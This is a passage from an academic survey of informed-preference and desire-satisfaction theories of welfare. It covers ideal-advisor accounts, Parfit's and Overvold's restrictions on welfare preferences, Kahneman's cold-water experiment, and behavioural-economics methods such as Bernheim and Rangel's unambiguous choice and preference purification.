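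Rough accuracy is a good defence if an adviser's preferences are only evidence of what is good for someone. It may not help a theorist who thinks that those preferences *make* things good, because there is then no independent ranking for the adviser to approximate. One commenter on the post offers that theorist a better answer, which is that if some equally well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others another, neither life is better for her. This treats a conflict between advisers the same way as Maya's gap between teaching and nursing. Many pairs of lives may then have no ranking, but every well-informed version of Lonnie could still agree about the milk.

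Sobel also thinks that an adviser without our limitations might no longer appreciate what we value. Murphy quotes his claim that these limitations "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". At the extreme, an adviser who had known perfection might conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, another forum post, replies that this adviser would be seeing ordinary life as a loss compared with her own position, and that if she considered the actual person's experience, she would see that small improvements could bring great joy. This reply extends Railton's approach, since his adviser also judges from the actual person's circumstances.

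The same commenter notes that someone who lived as a heroin addict would learn to want heroin desperately, but denies that this is a reason to want it now. He suggests that an adviser should judge a person's possible lives by her present values, without taking on the desires she would have in each. This would remove the conflict between separate judgements in Sobel's fifth step, but it would also give present values more authority than some theorists want. If the woman who refuses schooling would come to value it only by going to school, an adviser who kept to her present values might agree that she should stay at home.

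Rosati (1995), who calls theories like Railton's "Ideal Advisor" accounts, doubts that the idea of such an adviser is coherent. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati thinks choosing between lives differs from choosing between licorice and peach ice cream. Your tastes will be the same whichever ice cream you eat, but a life of sympathetic attention to others develops sensibilities that a life of resolute obtuseness would stifle. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is very hard to imagine.

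### Whether the person would care

Rosati also objects that, even if a fully informed adviser is possible, the person may have no interest in the adviser's recommendations. Rosati's premise is that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. To understand her options fully, the adviser may need emotional capacities that she lacks, and these may lead the adviser to care about different things. In Norlin's example, someone freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser has to empathise with the friends to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, and so wants her to stop. If she has no empathy, the adviser's wish may move her no more than an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self's wish for chocolate pie would move someone who hates chocolate to order it.

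Norlin thinks this objection works only against theories that require *full* information. We could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing. Rosati might accept this, since she appeals to conditions in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. Maya could learn that her neighbour has no other visitors without becoming someone else. But a limit on information shouldn't apply to facts about means. Even if the petrol were undetectable, it would still be bad for the man, and an adviser could tell him so without changing what he cares about.

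Rosati raises a related worry, that people ask what kind of person to be and may have ideals that conflict with their present motives. Beaulieu (1997) responds by counting these ideals among the person's motives, so an adviser can take them into account. If the blunt friend has no empathy but wishes she were kinder, she already has a reason to listen. If she has no such wish, Rosati's objection still applies to her.

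### Which way of presenting the facts is correct

David Velleman objected to Brandt's theory in 1988 on the ground that the same fact may affect a person's desires differently depending on whether it is represented in words, pictures, diagrams or metaphors. The facts don't determine which representation to use, and Brandt can't choose the one that leads to the best desires, because he wants to define good desires as the ones a person would have once informed. So there may be no single answer to what an informed person would want.

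Suppose that before choosing, Maya watches either a film of the neighbour eating alone or a film of her own next day at work, when she can barely stay awake. Both films are accurate, but she might choose the visit after the first and an early night after the second. Showing her both doesn't settle whether she would prefer the visit or the early night if the film she sees last has the stronger effect. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem raises the same difficulty with words alone.

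The best reply is similar to the one about conflicting advisers. We can say that Maya ideally prefers the visit only if she would prefer it under every accurate and complete presentation of the facts. If her preference would depend on the presentation, we treat the two evenings as unranked. This doesn't change the verdict in the clearest cases, since no accurate film about petrol would make the man want to drink it.

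Loeb (1995) also discusses the manner of presentation, and traces the trouble to the causal approach that such theories share. Brandt's process counts any change in desire that the facts cause, whether or not they are a reason for it. For example, someone who repeatedly and vividly pictured what goes on in her stomach might lose all interest in dinner with friends, even though she had learned nothing to suggest that the dinner was a bad idea. Loeb thinks that Railton explains better than Brandt why informed desires are an improvement, but only by idealising so much that he weakens the link between a person's good and what can move her. Loeb concludes that we should abandon the approach. A defender could require that a preference change only because the person understands her options better, but would then have to say how understanding differs from mere influence.

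### Why idealise at all

David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what reason there is to improve people's preferences. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if the reading on your watch *made* it that time, no reading could be wrong, and you would have no such reason to change the battery. Defenders of ideal preferences usually hold that a person's informed preferences make things good for her, so they can't justify requiring information by saying that it helps her detect what is good for her independently of those preferences.

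Defenders could point out that informed preferences give more plausible results, as in the petrol example. Enoch thinks this isn't enough, because we could construct many theories to fit the results we want. He concludes that defenders face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to count actual desires, which connect a person's good to the person as she is, but doing so gives hopeless results. Counting ideal desires gives better results, but the obvious reason for idealising assumes that value exists independently of desire. Enoch makes an exception for anyone who offers the theory as a revision of our ordinary idea of value. This is a large concession, because Sobel lists Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams among those who wrote in that spirit.

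Sobel's main reply is that information makes a desire more truly a desire for its object. Someone may want to marry her high school sweetheart without realising how incompatible they are. In a sense, she wants the marriage as she falsely imagines it rather than the marriage she would get. To find out whether she wants the actual marriage, we have to ask what she would want if she had an accurate idea of it. For that, she needs only facts about what the marriage would be like, and none about whether it would be good for her.

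Sobel compares idealising preferences to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester cleans her palate between flavours, makes sure she is equally hungry each time and varies the order. These steps help her experience each flavour accurately, and nobody has to know in advance which one she should prefer. Sobel also doubts that his opponents have explained why philosophers find ideal preferences attractive. He argues that people who wanted a theory that confirmed what they already believed would be unlikely to choose one whose answers are so hard to find out.

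Sobel discusses another interpretation of the ice cream test: the taster may have wanted an enjoyable flavour all along, and she only learns from the test which flavour will satisfy that desire. Donald Hubin generalises this approach by relying on a person's actual *intrinsic* desires, meaning her desires for things for their own sake. He can explain why the petrol is bad for the man without appealing to hypothetical desires. But Enoch asks Hubin for a justification too, since Hubin also counts some actual desires and ignores others.

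Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and they have not settled the dispute. Sobel's reply seems convincing, but it supports only some of the proposed improvements. It justifies Sidgwick's forecast and Lewis's imagination, because both give a person a more accurate idea of her options. It doesn't obviously justify putting her in a calm mood, as Harsanyi does, or repeating the facts to her until a desire fades, unless these also help her see her options accurately.

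Railton can reply differently, by accepting the comparison with the watch. On his account, Lonnie-Plus tracks the facts about Lonnie's constitution and circumstances that make clear fluids suit him. These facts are independent of Lonnie-Plus's preferences and hold whether or not anyone idealises Lonnie. But countless facts about Lonnie are irrelevant to his good, and Railton counts as relevant those that would lead Lonnie-Plus to his advice. Enoch could therefore ask again why that advice should determine which facts are relevant.

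### Evidence about what nobody can observe

Maya's ideal preference, however precisely we define it, is one of Harsanyi's unobservable "theoretical constructs". A claim about what she would prefer can still be true, just as it is true that a lump of sugar would dissolve in water even if nobody ever puts it there. We know this about sugar from its composition and from what happens to other lumps. It is harder to find out what a person would prefer if better informed, partly because we have no comparable theory of how information changes what people want.

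Simply giving Maya the information doesn't solve the problem. Railton warns that it may change the preference we hoped to measure, since someone with vastly more knowledge may have a different psychology. Even the adviser may be unable to set aside her own desires when considering what she would want in the actual person's place. Railton notes that ordinary surveys have the same difficulty, because asking people about their preferences tends to change their answers. He takes this as a reason to be cautious rather than to give up.

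What Jack says and does about his smoking can also be evidence of his informed preference. If an addict has weighed the relevant facts, Harsanyi accepts his considered decision as his informed preference, whether he decides to quit or continue. We can't predict his choice from the medical facts alone. Harsanyi expects most patients in great pain at the end of their lives to want strong painkillers, even addictive ones, but Sigmund Freud refused them in his last illness because he would rather think in torment than be unable to think clearly.

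We can also consult people who have tried the options. John Stuart Mill proposed ranking two pleasures by the preferences of people who have experienced both, and Sobel observes that we do something similar when we ask locals which restaurants are good. Such advice is useful if the advisers' tastes are like ours. It is less useful for choices that change the chooser, because someone who has been a nurse for twenty years may value nursing partly because the work changed her preferences.

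The most direct evidence comes from choices that people revise after learning or discussing something. The new demands of the women in Andhra Pradesh suggest that they would have wanted clean water all along if they had been better informed. But the government programme may only have persuaded them that asking was worthwhile, or its enthusiasm may have swayed them. To separate these explanations, a researcher could ask the women beforehand what they would choose if they were sure of getting it. She could then present the same facts to different groups in different words and order, and ask them again a year later. If the groups reached the same view and kept to it, that would be some evidence that they responded to the facts rather than the presentation.

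No such study would reach the full information that Railton imagines, so anyone who wants to use ideal preferences must extrapolate from limited evidence. This applies both to economists attempting what they call "preference purification" and to designers who hope an AI system could act on people's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want if they knew and understood more. Maya's friend can at least tell her that the neighbour has no other visitors and see what she does. If she goes once, she may only be responding to the way her friend told her. If she goes again the following week, she will know better what the visits are like, but she will also have got to know the neighbour and may want to go for reasons she didn't have before.

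## Welfare preferences: which preferences bear on a person's own good

Even if the friend could establish that a fully informed Maya would put the visit first, he wouldn't know whether it would be good for her, because she would go for the neighbour's sake. He would also need to know which of her preferences bear on how her own life goes.

### A stranger's recovery

The best-known example of a preference that doesn't bear on a person's own good comes from Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing of it. On the theory that a person's life goes best when it best fulfils all his desires, the recovery improves Parfit's life. He finds this implausible and rejects the theory.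 Philosophers often speak of "the stranger on the train", but Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* traces the train to an earlier version of the case in Parfit's book.

Idealising the desire does not solve the problem. Parfit could know everything about the disease and still want the stranger to live. Even Railton's adviser, who considers the actual person's circumstances, might want that person to care about strangers. The problem remains because a desire counts as fulfilled once the thing wanted happens, whether or not the person feels or learns anything, and people want many things that have little to do with their own lives.

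### Whether self-sacrifice is possible

Overvold's *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice* (1980) raises a related objection. An act of self-sacrifice must be voluntary, the agent must know what she will lose by it, and it must leave her worse off than some alternative would have. Suppose that whatever she would most want to do with full information is, by definition, in her interest. If she acts voluntarily, she does what she most wants to do. If she also knows the facts, she would want the same thing with full information, so the act is in her interest and is not a sacrifice. The theory therefore makes self-sacrifice impossible, including the self-sacrificing acts that Sen attributes to commitment.

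Thomas Schwartz makes the same complaint in an essay in *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (1982). In his example, he and his daughter both badly need medical treatment, and he can afford it for only one of them. Knowing all the facts, he prefers that she get it. A theory that equates his welfare with the satisfaction of his preferences implies that her treatment is better for him than his own would be.

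Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, replies that the objection defeats only desire theories that have a person rank the whole lives she could lead and treat her favourite as the best for her. His own theory, which he used in the case of the thirsty hiker, values each life by subtracting the frustrated desires within it from the satisfied ones. He applies this to Overvold's example of a father who gives up his life so that the insurance money will put his four sons through college. If the father's shortened life contains satisfactions worth 30 and frustrations worth 10, and the longer one would have contained satisfactions worth 200 and frustrations worth 60, some of them from failing his sons, the totals are 20 and 140. The father makes a sacrifice because he prefers the shorter life although the longer one would be better for him.

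Heathwood argues that a person who vividly understood these totals would not have to prefer the longer life. In his example, an evil genius offers a good Samaritan two lives. In the first, she lives in luxury and wants nothing else, while everyone else is miserable. In the second, she toils and hates it while everyone else flourishes, and she no longer cares that they do. She can see that the first life would satisfy more of her desires and still choose the second.

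This reply allows for self-sacrifice, but the simple version of the theory still counts the stranger's recovery as a benefit to Parfit. It also produces utilities that may not represent any ranking the person holds, since the father ranks the two lives in the opposite order.

Parfit has another objection to adding up satisfactions. Suppose someone injects you with an addictive drug and guarantees you a lifetime's supply. Every morning you will intensely want another dose and get it at once. Neither the craving nor the dose is pleasant or painful. You would rather not be an addict, but this wish is mild, and the satisfied cravings soon outweigh it in the total. Adding up satisfactions therefore implies that the injection improves your life. We can't avoid this conclusion by ignoring desires that people would prefer not to have, because someone in agony would prefer not to have her intense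 desire for the pain to stop, and that desire surely counts.

Parfit proposes counting only *global* preferences, which are about a part of one's life considered as a whole, or about all of it. Your preference not to be an addict is global, and in forming it you already take the morning cravings into account. But the father's choice between two lives is also a judgement about whole lives, and it includes his concern for his sons. If we rely on such judgements, we need some way to remove that concern.

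### Two restrictions and a parent's hopes

Parfit proposes to count only desires about one's own life, and calls the result the Success Theory. His test case is a parent in exile who can never learn what happens to his children. If an avalanche kills one of them, this doesn't make the parent's life go worse. But if the children's lives go badly partly because of mistakes he made in raising them, he has failed to be a successful parent, which is one of the things he most wanted to do with his life. Parfit thinks this is bad for the parent even if he never finds out, and even if the children's lives go badly only after his death.

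It is hard to separate the two cases by how the desire is worded. The exile could say that he wants to live the life of someone whose children do well, which makes the avalanche sound like a failure in his own life. Parfit replies that this isn't really a desire about his life. When Parfit cuts his cheek shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where one more cheek was later cut, but nothing has happened to Confucius. Similarly, the avalanche changes what we can truly say about the exile without changing his life. This seems right, though it assumes we already know which changes count as changes to a life.

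Overvold offers a more exact test in his own essay in *The Limits of Utilitarianism*. A desire bears on a person's welfare only if what she wants couldn't logically happen at a given time unless she existed at that time. A mother's wish for her son to be healthy fails this test because he could be healthy after her death, but her wish to watch him graduate passes because she would have to exist to watch him.

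Almost any desire can be reworded to pass the test. Overvold's example is a man who wants his present wife to be happy. If he were dead, she would be his widow rather than his wife, so the wish, worded this way, requires him to exist. Overvold therefore asks what the person would choose if she were fully informed and desired only outcomes that require her existence. The husband would then have no independent concern for the woman who happens to be his wife, so rewording that concern couldn't make it count. If he still wanted to be the one who makes her happy, that wish would count.

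The table shows how these theories apply to a mother's hopes for her son. Each column shows whether the event is bad for *her*. "Hedonism" here means that only her experiences matter.

| Event | All desires count | Parfit's restriction | Overvold's restriction | Hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An avalanche kills her son, and she never learns of it | Yes | No | No | No |
| His life goes badly because of her mistakes, and she never learns of it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if her own success as a parent matters to her | No |
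| The same, but after her death | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| She sees his life go badly and grieves | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Overvold's test implies, as expected, that the father who gave up his life for his sons' education made a sacrifice, because he would have chosen to live if he had no independent concern for them. The test also allows unselfish acts to benefit the agent, because it counts the happiness she would get from helping. But it bases a loving parent's interests on what she would want if she didn't love her child for the child's own sake, and she might then not care much about being a good parent either.

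Both restrictions may exclude too much. Heathwood gives the example of a fan who desperately wants her team to win. The victory isn't an event in her life, and it doesn't require her to exist, yet it seems good for her. A hedonist would count her pleasure in the victory, so it would be strange for a desire theory to ignore the desire behind it. Brandt, in *Overvold on Self-Interest and Self-Sacrifice*, found Overvold's condition counterintuitive and concluded that we should reject the desire theory altogether.

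Schwartz considers some simpler restrictions on which preferences count toward a person's welfare. Counting only self-interested preferences makes the theory circular or nearly so, because a self-interested preference is one that aims at the person's own welfare. Excluding only ethical preferences still counts a Mafia godfather's wish to make sacrifices so that his son can prosper in crime. If we exclude every preference that involves other people, we can't say that it is sometimes good for someone to marry.

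Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, ties welfare to what attracts a person, developing Heathwood's distinction between attraction and merely behavioural wanting. Jill would love wine with dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband to stay sober. She prefers the water in the behavioural sense, but she is attracted to the wine, so her preference for wine is the one that counts. This view excludes preferences that people act on only from duty. It doesn't exclude a parent's hopes, because nothing attracts most parents more than the thought of their children doing well, and Parfit's sympathy for the stranger may be just as heartfelt.

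### A moral filter does a different job

Some philosophers exclude certain preferences for moral reasons, even if satisfying them would benefit the person who has them. Harsanyi, for example, excludes antisocial preferences, including those that come from malice, envy and resentment. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he argues that our moral commitments to other people are based on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. On this view, a malicious person still belongs to the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality doesn't count in deciding what the community should promote.

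Harsanyi's filter implies only that other people have no reason to help someone satisfy a cruel preference, which leaves open whether satisfying it would be good for him. Parfit imagines someone who, knowing the alternatives, would most prefer a life of secretly causing as much pain as he can. On the Success Theory, that life would be best for him, and the filter is compatible with this. A mother's wish for her son's recovery easily passes the filter, though it may do nothing for her own welfare. Gauthier quotes Harsanyi as including, among a person's personal preferences, those based on the interests of people she cares about.

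BLTC Research's *Preference* explains that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguished *personal* preferences, about what I do or get, from *external* preferences, about what other people do or get. He thought that equal respect for individuals requires us to ignore external preferences when we distribute goods and opportunities, because otherwise we count some people twice.

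Suppose a town can afford either a theatre or a swimming pool. Five residents would use the theatre and four would use the pool. Two others would use neither, but they admire athletes and want the swimmers to have their pool. The pool wins by six to five if everyone's preference counts equally, but the theatre wins by five to four if only personal preferences count, meaning what people want for their own use. The swimmers get their pool in the first case because those two residents admire them. If the two despised swimmers instead, the same procedure would count their hostility against the pool.

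The town has technically counted each resident's preference once, so Dworkin's argument is persuasive only if we think the weight of a person's interests shouldn't depend on whether others like her. That seems right for prejudice, but it also excludes preferences that come from kindness. If a clinic has one dose of medicine and two children need it equally, a child whose parents want her to have it shouldn't get priority over an orphan. The parents' wishes are external preferences but not antisocial, so Dworkin's filter removes them and Harsanyi's doesn't.

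Sen and Williams add a case in which the external preference is the stronger one. A man doesn't want to read a certain book, but wants even more that a particular woman not read it. They argue that the strength of this desire needn't give it more moral weight, because what each person reads is their own business. A welfare restriction would also discount this desire, but on the ground that it has little to do with how well his life goes.

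### Preferences as evidence

Attempts to define welfare by some subset of preferences may have the order of explanation backwards. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) conclude from cases of altruism and false belief that welfare isn't preference satisfaction, and they treat preferences only as evidence of welfare. Decancq reports that Hausman compares this view, on which people prefer things because those things are good for them, to Socrates' claim in Plato's *Euthyphro* that the gods love what is holy because it is holy.

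This removes Schwartz's circularity, because someone gathering evidence about welfare can use the idea of a self-interested preference even though a definition of welfare can't. The friend can ask Maya which evening she thinks would be best for *her*, and she can answer "sleep" without either of them defining welfare. Her answer is useful as long as she understands her options and is honestly trying to judge her own good.

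Hausman (2012), in *Why Satisfy Preferences?*, argues that when people's preferences are poor evidence of what would benefit them, others have little reason to satisfy those preferences. Even then, respect for people may be a reason to let them decide.

Sarch objects that Hausman and McPherson still need to show that self-interested preferences are reliable evidence of welfare, or at least the best we have. To test this, we would compare preferences with welfare in cases where we know both, which requires some independent idea of welfare. Decancq is similarly puzzled that Hausman doesn't define what it means for something to be good for a person. But a full theory may not be necessary. We can be confident that chronic pain is bad for people and friendship is good for them, and check whether their preferences fit these judgments. This check is much less useful where people disagree about what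 a good life contains.

*A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* defends the older view that satisfying informed preferences constitutes welfare. The two views differ over a case Parfit takes from John Rawls, in which a man knows he could make great progress in mathematics but prefers to spend his life counting blades of grass. If informed preferences about his own life constitute welfare, counting grass is best for him. If they are only evidence, he may have misjudged what is good for him, even though he has all the other facts right.

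### Pleasure and objective lists

Hedonists and objective-list theorists can each say that preferences might be evidence of something else that is good for a person. For hedonists, this is pleasure and the absence of pain. Parfit doubts that these are two distinctive sensations, since quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy feel nothing alike. He suggests that pleasant experiences are alike in that we want them while we are having them. A hedonist who accepts this still uses preferences, but only those about one's own experience. The theory explains why the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit Parfit, who never learns of it. It also implies that a deception can't harm someone who never discovers it or feels any effect of it, which many people find hard to believe.

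Objective-list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent, and his examples of bad things include being deceived and losing one's dignity. Objective-list theorists agree with the Success Theory that the exile's failure as a parent is bad for him, but they think he wanted to be a good parent because that is a good thing to be. They also think the mathematician who counts grass is missing something valuable, whatever he prefers. On this theory, however, the best life for a person may be one that does not appeal to them. A hybrid theory, which Heathwood suspects Parfit found most attractive, combines subjective and objective elements, for example by requiring that a person enjoy or want things that are worth having.

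### Cold water and hypothetical jobs

If welfare consists partly in experience, researchers can compare what people choose with what they feel. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman used "experienced utility" for the pleasure or pain of an experience as it happens, and "decision utility" for the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. Kahneman, Fredrickson, Schreiber and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, found a way to separate the two. In one trial, each of 32 male students put one hand in painfully cold water (14°C) for 60 seconds. In another, he put the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenters slowly warmed the water to 15°C. Those last 30 seconds were still unpleasant, but less so for most participants. Half had the short trial first and half the long one. Each then chose which trial to repeat.

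Twenty-two of the 32 (69%) chose the long trial, although it contained all the pain of the short one plus another half-minute of milder pain, and therefore more pain in total. The researchers argue that people remember an unpleasant episode mainly by its worst and final moments and give little weight to how long it lasted. They think the long trial left a better memory because it ended less painfully.

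The students' choices were self-interested, and they had just tried both options, so the result is a serious problem for anyone who treats such choices as reliable evidence of experience. Hausman and McPherson could reply that misleading memories left the students poorly informed. Supporters of ideal preferences could add that the students might have switched if they had seen a record of their pain, which the experiment didn't test. The result also doesn't show that welfare is the sum of momentary feelings, since someone could reasonably care how an episode ends, though nothing suggests that these students thought a gentler ending was worth 30 extra seconds of pain. In *Hedonism and Welfare Economics* (2010), Hausman rejects Kahneman's proposal to treat the sum of momentary feelings as welfare, and argues that economists do better to measure welfare by preference satisfaction.

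In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), the economists Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Rees-Jones asked whether people would knowingly choose an option other than the one they expected to make them happiest. They surveyed 2,699 people, drawn from a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a national telephone survey and the students of Cornell University. In one question, respondents compared a job paying $80,000 a year that allowed about seven and a half hours of sleep a night with one paying $140,000 that allowed about six. They said which option they would choose and which they expected to give them greater well-being, described in terms such as happiness or satisfaction with life.

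The two answers agreed 83% of the time, and the differences were systematic. An option's expected effects on people's sense of purpose, control over their lives, social status and family's happiness helped to predict their choices, even after the economists allowed for predicted well-being. Predicted well-being was still the best single predictor. Most respondents, then, didn't think they were choosing the option that would make them less happy. But in a substantial minority of answers, respondents expected the other option to make them happier, so those answers can't be explained as failed attempts to maximise happiness.

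These were hypothetical choices and forecasts, so the study doesn't show how anyone would have felt in either job. It also doesn't show whether people who chose less happiness were choosing less welfare. Decancq cites a related survey, by three of the same economists and a colleague, in which the happiness of one's family was a major component of welfare. He takes this to show that preferences aren't purely self-interested, but it could equally mean that a family's happiness is part of a person's own good. A mother who turns down the better-paid job so that her son can stay at his school might be giving something up for him, or she might be succeeding at what she most wants to do with her life. She could give the same two answers to the survey in either case.

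## Estimating welfare from inconsistent choices

Even someone who thinks only of her own good may choose differently when nothing changes except how the options look to her. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, students choosing between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who received the mug first and then said at which prices they would sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, although both groups were deciding whether to go home with the mug or the money. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) observe that the gap seems irrational but doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

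In one field experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, than workers who chose after lunch, even when the snacks would arrive at the same time of day. Being hungry now is a poor reason to order a Mars bar for next week, but it doesn't follow that a healthier snack, such as an apple, would be better.

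### Unambiguous choice

One response is to rely only on the parts of a person's behaviour that agree with each other. Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond Revealed Preference* (working paper 2008, final version 2009) represents each decision as a pair (X, d), called a *generalised choice situation*. X is the set of options open to the person. The *ancillary condition*, d, is a feature of the situation that may affect her choice but that a planner treats as irrelevant when evaluating the result. Examples are the time at which she chooses, the order of the options, and which option she will get if she does nothing.

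As with Sen's last apple, economists have to decide which details belong in the description of an option and which go into d. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else decided for the chooser. A planner choosing a red or green car for a woman can ask which she would choose, because the colours stay the same whoever chooses. But he can't give her "the car she picks for herself at noon", so the time of choice belongs in d. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other economists may draw the line elsewhere, and their method works wherever it is drawn.

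An option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P\* y, if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary condition. Suppose Maya can scroll on her phone (S), practise music (M) or sleep early (Z). She makes some of these choices in the morning for the evening ahead, and others at 9 p.m. with her phone buzzing beside her.

| Options open to Maya | Her choice in the morning | Her choice at nine |
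|---|---|---|
| S, M | M | S |
| S, Z | Z | S |
| M, Z | M | M |
| S, M, Z | M | S |

She never chooses sleep when music is available, so M P\* Z. But her choices between scrolling and music vary, as do her choices between scrolling and sleep, so those two pairs are unranked. A planner arranging her evening could choose music over sleep, but couldn't choose between music and scrolling.

Maya's morning choices fit the order M, Z, S, and her choices at nine fit the order S, M, Z. P\* ranks one evening above another only when both orders do, so two utility functions can together represent it, as two did for her gap between teaching and nursing. Bernheim and Rangel prove that utility functions can represent P\* in this way whenever a person chooses consistently within each ancillary condition and can face every set of options under every condition.

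P\* can't form a cycle. Suppose a P\* b, b P\* c and c P\* a. If the person had to choose among a, b and c, any choice would contradict the definition, because she unambiguously chooses one of the other two over it. Her choices between pairs can still form a cycle, such as tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea. If she takes tea when all three are available, P\* ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa, but leaves tea and cocoa unranked. To apply the method, then, we need to know or predict what she would choose from larger sets.

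P\* also never ranks another option in a set above the one she picks from it. Bernheim and Rangel show that any other criterion with this property ranks fewer pairs than P\* does. But P\* can still leave a lot undecided. They imagine a shopper who picks strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. Under P\*, taking nothing may be best for her, because she chose it, but strawberry may also be best, because she chose it over each alternative when the decision was less overwhelming.

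### Which choices to leave out

Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to make the ranking more complete by ignoring choices they have reason to suspect. If we ignore everything Maya chooses at nine, she unambiguously chooses music over sleep and sleep over scrolling. If we ignore her morning choices instead, scrolling comes first, then music, then sleep. Either way the ranking has no gaps, but scrolling moves from the bottom to the top, and we can't tell from the table which column to delete.

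Maya can't settle this just by telling us which of her choices to trust. If we ask her in the morning, her answer is itself a choice, made away from the phone. Bernheim and Rangel point out that any decision about how to decide is likewise just another choice. We would need a reason to give it more authority than the others, and looking for that reason in a further choice leads to a regress like Bermúdez's.

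Bernheim and Rangel propose ignoring a choice if the person misunderstood what she was choosing between. For example, American visitors to Britain are sometimes injured because they look only to the left before stepping into the road. Stepping out doesn't show that they wanted to be hit, because they weren't attending to the traffic. Evidence of such misunderstanding can come from psychology, neuroscience or a simple test of what the person knew. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that drug cues disrupt a brain system that forecasts rewards, so we should rely on the choices an addict makes away from those cues.

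Maya may pick up her phone each night expecting to scroll for ten minutes, then put it down at midnight. If so, her choices at nine rest on a false forecast. We could confirm this by asking her beforehand how long she expects to scroll. But if she knows how long she will scroll, she hasn't misunderstood anything, so both columns stay under Bernheim and Rangel's test and the gaps remain.

In *Which choices merit deference*, Ferreira describes a stricter proposal, that only choices made after rational deliberation are reliable evidence of welfare. In the snack experiment, this would usually favour the apple if we had evidence that people deliberate when they choose in advance and act on impulse when the food is in front of them. It would favour Maya's morning choices for the same reason. However, Bernheim and Rangel mention the opposite view, that people properly appreciate a reward only in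 the moment and over-intellectualise it from a distance. Psychologists can find out whether a buzzing phone makes Maya impulsive, but their measurements don't show whether an impulsive evening is worse for her.

### Subtracting the error

Other economists assume that a person has a consistent ranking underneath her inconsistent choices, and try to recover it by modelling her mistakes. They call this ranking her *latent preferences*, and Hausman calls recovering it *preference purification*.

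Infante and colleagues describe a version of the method by Han Bleichrodt, José Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker. A doctor has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, and has the patient's answers to a survey about hypothetical gambles with her health. The answers are inconsistent with expected utility theory, so the doctor fits cumulative prospect theory instead, a model in which people distort probabilities and weigh losses more heavily than gains. The doctor then keeps the fitted utilities, removes the distortions and picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

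Suppose, for simplicity, that the patient's utility rises evenly with years of healthy life, that she treats probabilities correctly, and that she gives losses twice the weight of gains. An operation has an even chance of adding three healthy years or taking away two. With her own weights, its value is ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 × 2 = −0.5, so the model predicts that she would refuse. Without the extra weight on losses, its value is ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5, and the doctor operates. But the survey can't show that the extra weight was an error, because losing health she already has may really be worse for her than missing an equal gain.

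Purification is easier to defend when it corrects a belief. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin use a person's bets to infer what she thinks the odds are, assuming she prefers more money to less. If her beliefs don't match the real frequencies, Kőszegi and Rabin work out what she would have chosen with correct beliefs. Similarly, Infante and colleagues accept that households are making a mistake when confusing tariffs lead them to pay more than they need to for identical electricity. In both cases we can check the person's view against an external fact, such as a frequency or a price, but we have no such check on how much she should dislike losses.

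Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made latent preferences the basis of a political programme, *libertarian paternalism*. Sunstein describes it as preserving freedom of choice while steering people in certain directions. In their best-known example, cafeteria customers take more of whatever the director displays most prominently. She has to put something at the front, and she can't just give customers what they would have chosen anyway, because that depends on the display. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein say that such interventions should make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. This standard is close to the full-information theories of ideal preference, but it is meant to guide practical decisions like the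 cafeteria director's.

Sugden (2018), in *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’*, complains that *Nudge* switches between two interpretations of this standard. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, argues that the idea of a latent preference is also ambiguous. A latent preference could be an attitude the customer already has but fails to act on. In that case, everyone who chooses inconsistently acts against her own better judgement, which Thoma thinks is plainly false of people whose choices fit Allais's pattern. Or it could be an attitude she would have if she reasoned perfectly, but then we need some reason to think it expresses what she cares about now.

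### The rational agent inside the person

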